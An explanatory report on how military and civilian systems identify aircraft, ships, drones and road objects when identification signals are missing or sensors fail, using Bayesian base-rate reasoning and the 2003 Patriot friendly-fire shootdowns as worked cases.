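# How Autonomous Systems Handle Missing Identification Signals, Failed Sensors and Unknown Objects

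## What can be missing when a machine tries to identify an object?

Object identification is how a machine works out what its sensors have detected and, in military use, whose side the object is on. Air-defence batteries, military drones, self-driving cars and civilian drones all depend on it. Some objects are easy to identify because they transmit an identification signal, a message that gives their identity or position, but many transmit nothing. Equipment also fails, and software sometimes has to identify things that its designers never trained it on.

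The problem took its modern form with radar, which let operators detect aircraft at night and through cloud but not identify whose they were. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then the US Congress's advisory body on technology, described the early remedies in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). In 1937 British engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off, so that friendly echoes pulsed in a known pattern. This worked well for single aircraft, but the unsynchronised pulses from a group would have run together. Designers moved on to transponders, radio sets that transmit a reply when they receive a query. Civil aviation later adopted the same frequencies and message formats.

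### From echo to decision

A ground radar detects an approaching aircraft by sending out a pulse of radio energy and picking up the echo. Half the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, so an echo that arrives after one millisecond comes from something about 150 km away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Detection reveals little else about the object. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres, so something as small as an aeroplane appears as a blob on a conventional radar.

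Tracking joins successive blobs into a track, a record of one object's positions over time. A track gives the object's speed and heading, and once the object is identified, the track keeps that identity attached to it. But tracks break easily. Two aircraft that fly close together can merge into one echo, and a mountain can hide an aircraft. OTA gave the example of a surveillance plane whose radar has followed a fighter since it took off from an enemy airfield. If the radar loses the fighter behind a ridge, the next echo won't show where the fighter came from, which was the best evidence of its allegiance.

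Classification attaches a label to the track. *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the same OTA study, describes it as a series of narrowing questions about, for example, a warm blob in a tank gunner's thermal sight. Is it a rock or a vehicle? Does it have wheels or tracks? If it is a tank, who built it, and if foreigners did, are they allies? For the approaching aircraft, the labels might be airliner, fighter or missile, and then friendly, neutral or hostile.

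Sensor fusion combines data from several sources, such as a transponder reply, a camera image and a distant radar's report, into one estimate of what is present and where. It can fail even when part of the system has already identified the object correctly. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports in *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* that some command systems in a 2013 exercise off the US East Coast could not pass friendly identifications directly over Link 16, a military data network. This happened because the armed services had not implemented the latest message standard consistently.

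The system then needs a rule for deciding what to do about objects that remain ambiguous, which armed forces call rules of engagement. OTA contrasted two such rules. Because an aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, the US Navy's wartime rule was to assume that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove that it was friendly, or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area held fire unless they had positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, because there were further layers of defence behind them and one missed intruder would do less harm. An aircraft that produced the same echo and the same missing reply could therefore be fired on near a carrier but not in an area defended by fighters.

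### Silence, dropout and the unknown class

"The system failed to identify it" can describe three quite different situations.

The object may send no identification signal. AOPA, a US pilots' association, gives the Piper Cub as an example of an aircraft certified without an electrical system, and US rules let such aircraft fly in some airspace without broadcasting their position. A working radar can get a clear echo from a Cub, and light aeroplanes are a familiar class of object, so only the signal is missing.

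In a sensor dropout, the observer's own equipment stops supplying data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, runs a ground network that receives aircraft broadcasts. If the network goes down at one facility, controllers there receive no broadcasts from it, even though the airliners overhead are working normally and still transmitting every second.

An unknown object belongs to none of the classes that engineers trained the classifier to recognise. For example, a camera's software may have only the labels "bird", "aeroplane" and "helicopter". If a drone with a new shape appears, none of these labels fits, even if the image is sharp and the system receives the identity broadcast that the law requires.

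A drone approaching a hot-air balloon could face all three gaps at once. The balloon may carry no transmitter, low sun may blind the drone's camera, and the classifier may have no balloon class. Each gap needs a separate fix. Even if shading the lens removed the glare, the classifier would still have no class for the balloon.

Real accidents rarely involve only one of these problems. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado in Iraq. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed without anyone noticing, and that the battery was working alone because parts of its communications system were still in transit. The missing communications link cut the crew off from outside information, much as losing a sensor would. The Patriot system then classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system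 applied the wrong label from its existing list, which is a different failure from meeting an object outside the list.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative identification

A cooperative method relies on the object's help, such as a radio reply or national markings painted on a wing. A non-cooperative method uses features that can be detected without that help, such as the object's shape, its engine noise or the radar energy that bounces off it.

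Cooperative identification works at longer range and costs less, because it is easier to get information from a target that actively provides it. However, OTA pointed out that a cooperative system becomes useful only once virtually everyone in the area carries the equipment. Non-cooperative methods don't require targets to carry equipment, but they must distinguish types of aircraft or tanks by subtle differences, which usually takes more sensitive and expensive sensors.

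A non-cooperative object is any object that sends no usable identification signal. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and it can apply to an airliner with a failed transponder or to a glider.

### IFF

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query and reply between military platforms. An interrogator, usually with its antenna mounted alongside the radar's, sends the query in the direction of the radar beam so that the operator can match a reply to a particular echo. The transponder on the aircraft or ship can reply in all directions because the direction of the interrogator's antenna already indicates where the reply came from.

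The long-serving Mark XII system sends its question at 1.03 GHz and receives the reply at 1.09 GHz. In the simpler modes, which are unencrypted, the question is a pair of pulses, identified by the gap between them (3, 5 or 8 microseconds). The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² or 4,096 different answers. In Mode 4, the question includes up to 32 pulses of encrypted data that show the transponder that the interrogator is friendly, and the transponder responds only to such questions. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, has stronger encryption, and Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023) gives June 2020 as NATO's deadline for the change. NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* describes the US Navy branch's plans to install Mode 5 transponders on nearly every ship, submarine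 and aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, of the Navy, Army, Coast Guard and Military Sealift Command.

A friendly aircraft may fail to respond to an identification signal for ordinary reasons. Its transponder may be broken, as on the Tornado, or may hold the wrong code. The interrogator and transponder each need a cryptographic device, according to DSCA, the Pentagon agency that handles military sales to allies. Changing the codes on the Mark XII meant inserting printed keys mechanically. The aircraft may also belong to an ally that never bought the equipment; in 1993 few US allies used the Mark XII widely. Or an enemy may be jamming the frequency.

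An identification signal may also be missing because the pilot has switched off the IFF (identification friend or foe) set. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that in Vietnam they turned off their sets on entering enemy airspace because they feared a query would trigger the transponder and reveal them. A pilot who believes the set increases the danger has good reason to turn it off, so better encryption helps only if pilots trust it enough to leave the set on.

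Identification can also fail because the interrogator isn't working. At the start of its scheduled part in the 2013 exercise, the US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system could not come online. DOT&E traced the problem to the manual, which gave incorrect instructions for starting the Mode 5 interrogator. The ship would have been unable to tell a friendly aircraft with a working transponder from one that sent no reply.

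### ADS-B Out, AIS and Remote ID

Civilian signals need no question. The sender simply broadcasts, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the message.

Aircraft identify themselves with ADS-B Out equipment, which, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, transmits their location, ground speed, unique address and other data once per second, without encryption. Since January 2020, US rules have required it in the busiest controlled airspace, around major airports and in most airspace above 10,000 feet, with exemptions in some of these areas for balloons, gliders and aircraft without electrical systems. The position normally comes from GPS, so GPS interference can degrade or remove the broadcast even when the transmitter works. The address can also be wrong, especially with portable units, which the FAA prohibits for most uses. Pilots have to type the address into these units, and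 frequent typing errors have made aircraft disappear from controllers' displays.

Ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to send their identity, type, position, course, speed and navigational status to other ships and to shore stations. *AIS transponders*, a summary from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, lists who must carry it: ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Small fishing boats and yachts mostly fall below these limits, and a country can exempt certain ships that fly its flag. Crews must keep AIS on at all times, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information, but they can have a motive to switch it off. In 2004 the IMO's safety committee warned that publishing AIS data on the web could endanger ships and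 ports.

Remote ID does a similar job for drones. According to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024), it gives a drone's identity, location and altitude, along with the location of its control station or take-off point. It is required for every drone that needs FAA registration, which excludes recreational drones of 0.55 lb (250 g) or less. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Requirement* for Remote ID also lets people fly without it for authorised research, and inside FAA-recognised areas if they keep the drone in sight. This rule differs from others in placing the burden on the person flying the drone, who must land as soon as practicable if the signal stops. It includes no instructions for observers on the ground or in other aircraft on how to treat a drone that is not broadcasting.

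None of the three proves what it states. They are unencrypted declarations, useful because most senders are honest and most equipment works.

### Why IFF can confirm a friend but not an enemy

An object that sends a valid encrypted reply is almost certainly friendly, because only friendly forces should hold the codes. An enemy might still guess a valid reply, or record a genuine one and rebroadcast it.

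A missing reply does not show that an aircraft is an enemy. Enemy aircraft do not reply, but neither do neutral airliners, which carry no military codes, or friendly aircraft whose transponders are broken, switched off or loaded with an outdated key. OTA concluded that cooperative systems, which depend on a reply, are "really just friend identifiers". How much a missing reply should raise suspicion depends on what else is flying in the area, and it may add very little when many friendly aircraft are present.

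Mode 5 partly addresses this problem. Before firing, a platform can send a last query, called Lethal Interrogation, which can draw a reply even from a transponder in standby. This should reduce the number of friendly platforms that fail to reply, but it does not help identify neutrals. In the 2013 exercise, Patriot and Aegis, two of the systems that most need the feature, could not yet make full use of it.

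To identify an enemy positively, the shooter needs another kind of evidence, such as the type of aircraft, its radio and radar emissions or the airfield it came from. During the Cold War, the type of weapon was almost enough to tell the sides apart, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different equipment. This was no longer true in the 1991 Gulf War, when Syria, an ally, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France.

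### Objects that never transmit

Almost everything a self-driving car encounters is non-cooperative. Pedestrians, cyclists, deer, traffic cones, mattresses that have fallen off a lorry and most other cars broadcast no identity. Brake lights and reflective jackets are cooperative in OTA's broad sense, but the car still has to find and interpret them with its own sensors. The car can't infer anything from the absence of a signal, because it had no reason to expect one. It relies entirely on its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and on the software that classifies what they detect, so sensor dropout and unknown objects matter far more on the road than missing identification signals.

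The FAA sends pilots a picture of nearby traffic. In flight, that picture mostly leaves out objects known only from their raw radar echo. On the airport surface, the FAA includes them because vehicles there may not carry a transmitter.

The table sets out the usual default for each signal, meaning what the system or the people running it do when nothing arrives.

| Signal | Carrier | Common cause of silence | Usual default |
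|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Military aircraft and ships | Fault, wrong code, or pilot has switched it off | Rules of engagement decide: hostile near a carrier, possibly friendly in area defence |
| ADS-B Out | Aircraft in busy or high airspace | Never fitted, or GPS interference | Controllers use backup radar, or keep aircraft apart by procedure |
| AIS | Larger ships and all passenger ships | Vessel below the size limit, or crew has switched it off | Crews rely on radar and lookout |
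| Remote ID | Registered drones | Drone below the weight limit, or fault | The drone's own pilot must land as soon as practicable |
| None | Pedestrians, animals, debris, most cars | No transmitter exists | The car relies on its own sensors |

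## What does the absence of an identification signal prove?

A missing reply proves very little on its own. It raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile by an amount that depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact amount and is simplest to use with odds. If there is one hostile aircraft for every nine friendly ones, the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 9.

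odds after silence = odds before × P(no reply, given hostile) ÷ P(no reply, given friend)

The initial odds that an aircraft is hostile come from the base rate, the share of each kind of aircraft among all those in the area. A missing reply multiplies those odds by the share of hostiles that fail to reply, divided by the share of friends that fail to reply. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper for a US defence research institute, uses invented figures of 90% for hostiles and 40% for friends, which give a multiplier of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, a missing reply moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, so the probability rises from 10% to only 20%. A valid reply is stronger evidence. With these figures, a friend is six times as likely as a hostile to send one, so it cuts the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 10% to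 under 2%.

The value of a missing reply as evidence depends mostly on how reliable friendly transponders are. Even if no enemy ever replies, silence can multiply the odds that an object is an enemy rather than a friend by at most 1 divided by the fraction of friends that fail to reply. That limit is 2 if half of all friends fail to reply, and 50 if 2% fail.

Neutral aircraft lower the maximum weight further. Ralston counted them as friends, since the crew must not shoot them either, but airliners can't answer an encrypted query. If airliners make up a fifth of the non-hostile traffic, at least 20% of that traffic is always silent, so the weight can't exceed 5 however well the military sets work.

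### 41,000 sorties and nine missiles

The 2003 war in Iraq is an example of a very low base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days. In the same period, nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot batteries were defending.

Suppose a battery declares a track to be a missile if the track sends no reply and its flight path matches a missile's. Assume that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and 0.1% fly a matching path, with the two errors independent. Assume also that no missile replies and 90% of missiles fly a matching path.

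Of the 41,000 friendly flights, 820 are silent. If the crew went by silence alone, a silent track would have about a 1% chance of being a missile, because there are only nine missiles among the 820 silent aircraft. Checking the flight path as well rules out nearly all of those aircraft. The crew would then expect 820 × 0.001, or 0.82, false declarations and 9 × 0.9, or 8.1, true ones, so about 9% of declarations would be false. The odds formula agrees. Starting odds of 9 to 41,000, multiplied by 50 for the silence and by 900 for the flight path, come to about 10 to 1 in favour of a missile.

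If the reply failure rate is 6%, there are 2.46 false declarations, and the false share is 23%. This is worrying because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, which Mode 5 had not yet replaced, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary gives no failure rate, so it doesn't show whether 2% or 6% is closer to the actual rate.

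The example also understates the number of false declarations by counting each flight only once. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough that even very rare failures could cause a shootdown. Ten independent looks at each flight would multiply the expected false declarations by about ten. Real looks are less than fully independent, because a broken transponder fails to answer every battery. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, which are too few to test the assumed rates.

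OTA's *Avoiding Fratricide* argues that a 90% reliable identification system is adequate as a last check on top of existing procedures but disastrous as a replacement for them. If "90% reliable" means that the system recognises nine friends in ten, relying on it alone for 41,000 sorties would leave 4,100 friends unrecognised. As a last check, it would save nine in ten of the few friends that every other procedure had missed.

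### When two errors share a cause

Multiplying 2% by 0.1% is valid only if a friendly aircraft that sends no identification signal is no more likely than any other friendly aircraft to look like a missile. A single fault can easily break that assumption. For instance, an electrical failure might silence the transponder and also send the pilot into a fast, steep descent towards base.

Suppose that 1% of silent friends match the missile profile, instead of 0.1%, while the overall rates among friends stay at 2% for silence and 0.1% for matching the profile. Each test, measured separately, is as good as before, but 8.2 of the 820 silent aircraft now match, and half of all declarations are false. The correlation coefficient between the two errors is only about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the worst case, every friend that matches is also silent, so checking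 for silence rules out none of them.

| Assumed behaviour of friendly aircraft | False declarations | True declarations | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% silent, errors independent | 0.82 | 8.1 | 9% |
| 6% silent, errors independent | 2.46 | 8.1 | 23% |
| 2% silent, 1% of the silent ones match | 8.2 | 8.1 | 50% |
| 2% silent, every matching aircraft is silent | 41 | 8.1 | 84% |

Ralston also assumed that the sources are independent, and explained when that assumption is safe. Whether an observer on the ground can recognise an aircraft by eye shouldn't depend on its transponder. A report from a data network is less clearly independent, because it may rest on someone else's earlier IFF query. If a crew counts one missed reply twice in this way, its weight in his example rises from 2.25 to about 5 with no new evidence. He also found that adding three mediocre sources to the original four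 cut the share of friends wrongly declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, at a setting that catches half the enemies. That gain depends on all seven sources being independent.

### How sure is sure enough?

A probability doesn't settle whether to act. Let p be the probability that the object is a real threat, C_fp the cost of acting against something harmless (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of failing to act against a real threat (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and holding back costs p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when

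p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a miss, the battery should fire only when the probability that a track is a missile exceeds a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.909. In the worked example, a silent track that matches the profile has a probability of 0.908, just under that, so the battery should hold fire. At the 6% failure rate, the probability is 0.77, well below the threshold. But the coalition was worried about chemical warheads in 2003, which would make a miss worse. A commander who thought a miss was as bad as a wrong shot would use a threshold of 0.5 and fire in both cases.

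With braking, failing to act is the worse error. If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, a car should brake once the probability that the object is a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A car that braked for objects exactly at this threshold would make an average of 1,000 needless stops for every person it avoided hitting. An engineer who finds that rate intolerable has to improve the sensors or accept that needless stops do more harm than assumed, for example because the car behind may not stop in time.

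Soldiers adjust the threshold for firing without a formula. The OTA study reproduced a Pentagon diagram in which a shooter needs less confidence to fire the more danger he senses. In grave danger, he fires unless he is fairly sure that the target is friendly. Training exercises also showed that air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, in effect estimating the base rate of hostile aircraft from the last one they saw.

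Ralston rearranged the threshold so that it applies to the evidence alone. The combined weight of the evidence must exceed the odds that an aircraft is friendly, multiplied by the cost ratio. If 90% of aircraft are friendly and the cost ratio is 9, the threshold is 9 × 9, or 81. In his four-source example, the strongest possible evidence that an aircraft is hostile (no IFF reply, and "hostile" from a visual observer, a radar-type classifier and the data network) has a weight of 270. The system can therefore declare some aircraft hostile, though it identifies only 13% of enemies. If 99% of aircraft are friendly, the threshold rises to 99 × 9, or 891, which no combination of evidence can reach, so the lowest-cost policy is never to declare anything hostile.

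During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. They shot down no friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into Army air-defence areas, but they contributed almost nothing to air defence.

### The 1993 base-rate argument

OTA had reached the same conclusion in 1993. It argued that where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly, so a failure to answer an IFF query will probably not justify firing.

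The argument also assumes that friendly aircraft fail to identify themselves often enough to outnumber silent enemies. With the 2003 figures, this holds if the failure rate is above 9 in 41,000, or about one flight in 4,500. At a lower rate, silence alone would make a missile the more likely explanation. Nothing in the Defense Science Board's account suggests that Mode 4 was nearly that reliable, so the argument was sound for that war.

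Reasoning from the overall base rate fails when the aircraft isn't a random pick. Air forces have long set aside missile engagement zones, strips of airspace that friendly aircraft must stay out of, so that missile crews can treat anything inside as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross through undefended corridors instead. Because they are ordered to stay out of the zone, the base rate inside it is different, and a silent aircraft there is more suspicious than one outside. However, this protects friendly aircraft only if their pilots know where the zones and corridors are. Enemy forces can watch where friendly aircraft cross, so commanders have to move the corridors frequently, and a pilot who follows an outdated corridor may fly into a missile engagement zone.

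The argument also fails when letting an attacker through would be catastrophic, as in the defence of an aircraft carrier. If that is a hundred times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for shooting drops to a 1/101 chance that the aircraft is hostile, just under 1%. A silent aircraft with a 1.1% chance of being hostile is above that threshold, even though it is almost certainly a friend. The Navy's wartime rule of assuming that silent aircraft near a carrier are hostile can therefore be the less harmful policy even when the assumption is usually false, which is a strong reason to give returning pilots a dependable way to prove who they are.

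### Withholding a label

A reject option lets a system withhold a label instead of immediately choosing "friend" or "hostile". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the theory to the engineer C. K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, a classifier gives its most probable label only if that label's probability is high enough to justify the risk of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for a withheld one, and p is the probability that the object is hostile. The system should answer "hostile" if p is above 1 − c, answer "friend" if p is below c, and withhold the label in between. If c is 0.2, it answers only when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Once c reaches 0.5, choosing the more probable label is never worse than withholding one.

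When the penalties for the two errors are unequal, the gap between the thresholds is not centered on 0.5. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong shot, 1 for a missed enemy and 0.2 for withholding a label, the system should declare "hostile" only when the probability that the track is hostile is above 0.98, and "friend" only when it is below 0.2. The silent track from the worked example, at 0.908, falls in the gap, so the system should look again.

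That advice assumes there is time to look again. An aircraft at 300 metres per second covers 9 km in 30 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second. The penalty for withholding a label rises as the object gets closer. In the example, the two thresholds move toward each other as this penalty rises, and they meet at 0.91 when it reaches 0.91. From then on, the reject option is worthless, and the choice is again between firing and holding fire. If the designer fixes the penalty at one value for the whole encounter, the system will be too hasty at long range or too slow at short range.

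Abstaining often is dangerous too. Ralston found that a system allowed to mislabel at most 1% of friends and 1% of enemies met that limit by giving no identification a large fraction of the time. Those cases go back to a human operator, who may have no better information than the machine.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model's prediction is unreliable, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. The rule's threshold on p addresses only ambiguity. An object of a new kind can still receive a confident p, because the calculation assumes the object belongs to one of the known classes.

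### How NATO combines the evidence

NATO's standard procedure for this arithmetic is the Identification Data Combining Process. The contents list of the standard's 2009 edition, *STANAG 4162*, since replaced, includes a chapter on handling dependencies between sources. Engineers who built systems to the standard have publicly described how it works.

*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller) describes the version that Airbus uses in naval and ground command systems. The software first matches each sensor report to a track, then looks it up in a table of probabilities for that type of source, such as the chance of "no reply" from an object with a working transponder. A second table translates the result into a common set of categories: own, enemy or non-aligned, each either civil or military. The software checks the sources for contradictions, multiplies their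 probabilities and applies the base rate, which the standard calls the force mix ratio.

The last step uses a loss table. Its columns are the possible true identities and its rows are the possible decisions, including "suspect", "neutral" and "unknown". Each cell holds a loss, which measures how bad that decision is if that identity is the true one. The software multiplies each loss by the probability of the identity, adds up each row and recommends the decision with the lowest total. Choosing "unknown" also carries a loss, as in Chow's rule. Operators can load a different table when the alert state rises or when an object enters a self-defence zone, so the loss for "unknown" can change during an encounter. Bodenmüller's published table contains symbols instead of numbers, so it doesn't show the losses that any armed force actually uses.

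Systems that follow the standard can exchange the probabilities behind an identification, whereas older data links pass on only the identification itself. The receiving crew can then see what a "hostile" label is based on. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, reported on a prototype in a German air-defence control centre in 2000. They stressed that base rates enter the process only once, which prevents two centres from both applying them to the same aircraft. They judged that imprecise base rates caused no problem as long as the sensors were known and contributed something. However, they had helped to develop the standard, and their paper gives no error rates. It acknowledges that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, and that the parameters could be tuned only through intensive testing.

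### Silence with a reason

This arithmetic treats P(no reply, given friend) as a fixed number measurable in an exercise, which works if replies go missing through random faults. But IFF replies are often what statisticians call "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself or on something else that nobody recorded.

Silence is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when friendly pilots switch off their identification sets, as some did over enemy territory in Vietnam. OTA heard that crews had more recently done the same near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean, and that pilots facing Soviet forces expected to switch off long before they crossed enemy lines. An exercise over friendly territory might give a failure rate of 2%, and so a weight of 50 for silence, meaning that an enemy aircraft is 50 times as likely to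 be silent as a friendly one. If 60% of crews switch off near the front, the true weight there is at most 1.7. A battery that still used 50 would overstate the evidence about thirtyfold where it was most likely to fire.

Jamming has a similar effect. When an enemy blocks the frequency, no friendly aircraft in the area can reply. Friendly and hostile aircraft are then equally likely not to reply, so the likelihood ratio of a missing reply falls to 1, meaning it is no evidence either way. The jamming may still be a sign that an attack is coming. A crew should raise its estimate of how many hostile aircraft are nearby without treating any one aircraft's silence as evidence that it is hostile, which is hard to do under pressure.

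Ships pose the same problem. In Bodenmüller's tables, "AIS not received" covers both vessels that have no transmitter and vessels whose transmitter is not operating. A small fishing boat without a transmitter gets the same entry as a smuggler who has just switched one off. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a radar track of a vessel that was broadcasting AIS an hour ago.

*Application of Credibility Theory to Platform Identification* (Borden and Schwartz, 1986) concludes that Bayesian methods have limits where behaviour is purposeful instead of random. It proposes Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an analyst leave part of the belief uncommitted between "friend" and "hostile", where Bayes' rule requires a probability for each. A crew that leaves its belief uncommitted must still decide whether to fire. The paper's objection is fair when applied to the inputs to Bayes' rule.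 The rule still holds when pilots choose to be silent, but the failure rate then depends on their tactics and fears, and past exercises are a poor guide to it. The NATO process can partly allow for this, because engineers can prepare separate tables for special conditions such as jamming, but someone still has to estimate how many friends will be silent under those conditions.

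## Why have air defences shot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Most of these shootdowns resulted from several failures. A missing IFF reply removes the quickest proof that an aircraft is friendly, but the aircraft is shot down only if software or an operator labels it hostile and somebody fires. Before then, other units can still correct the label over a data link. Investigators have found faults at each of these steps, and two of the deadliest cases involved airliners whose transponders were working.

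### The Tornado over Kuwait

The best documented case is the RAF Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

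The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 equipment had passed a ground check before the engines started. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft didn't report a fault either. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any queries during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which the cockpit might not have shown. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times, but they were set correctly, so the checks didn't reveal the fault. The RAF had procedures for bringing home an aircraft with a dead IFF set, but the crew had no reason to use them because they thought their set was working.

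The inquiry also counted as a contributory factor that the battery had never loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The codes would not have helped if the fault was a power failure that shut down the whole transponder, including Mode 1.

The Patriot computer wrongly labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The missing reply had already helped to produce the missile label, so a crew who treated it as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence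 twice.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered it likely that a wider view of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise the track as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. Waiting would probably also have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have been killed while they waited. Their training had also not focused on spotting false alarms.

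American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command said the transponder failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. It also blamed airspace planners, who had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were and which way they pointed.

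Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and persistent critic of Patriot, doubted that the Tornado's IFF had failed. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he argued that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so nobody could verify that the operators had queried the aircraft properly. That is a fair objection to the battery's evidence, but it doesn't explain why the inquiry found no firm sign that the Tornado had replied to anyone else. Postol also pointed out that the only anti-radiation missile in the region flew at about 2,000 feet per second, while the Tornado was probably flying at little more than 800. If those speeds are right, a reasonably strict speed test would have distinguished the two.

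### The Hornet and the F-16

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18C Hornet back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The computer had misclassified the Hornet as a tactical ballistic missile, rather than as an anti-radiation missile like the Tornado. This error is harder to understand than the earlier one, because a ballistic missile, unlike a fighter, coasts along an arc for most of its flight.

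NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the Hornet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The military's summary gave no reason for the misidentification. It was released more than 20 months after White's death, according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation if they use the same classification software, because they can easily make the same mistake.

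False tracks appeared to be a wider problem. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described operators seeing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and others that were really American aircraft. Sometimes the system corrected itself. Once, a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue* whether such chronic faults had contributed to White's death. His account makes that plausible, but the military's published findings neither confirm it nor rule it out.

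Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The pilot had received a warning that a radar was targeting him, but the warning evidently did not identify whose radar it was. He assumed that it was Iraqi and launched a missile at it. The incident confused early counts of Patriot errors. In April 2003 CBS News described the loss of White's Hornet as the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, whereas the Defense Science Board later counted two Patriot firings at friendly aircraft and one aircraft firing at a Patriot.

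### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 Iraq war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports this as an 18% friendly-fire rate.

The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements that were friendly fire. The risk to a friendly aircraft on any one sortie was far lower, at roughly one in 20,000 (two losses in about 41,000 sorties). Both figures rest on the same two events. With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the friendly-fire share runs from about 2% to 52%, so the 18% would be a poor forecast for another war.

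The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls behind the incidents. One was the poor performance of Mode 4, which was more dangerous because few of the aircraft were enemies. Another was that air-defence systems did not share their data. The board wrote that the links and architecture needed for Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft to exchange data and match up their tracks were "simply not there", although planners tended to assume that this happened routinely. The board said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

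The board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the Army's training of operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when hesitation lets missiles through, but not airspace full of coalition aircraft. The board recommended more operator control and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

### Crews who trusted the software

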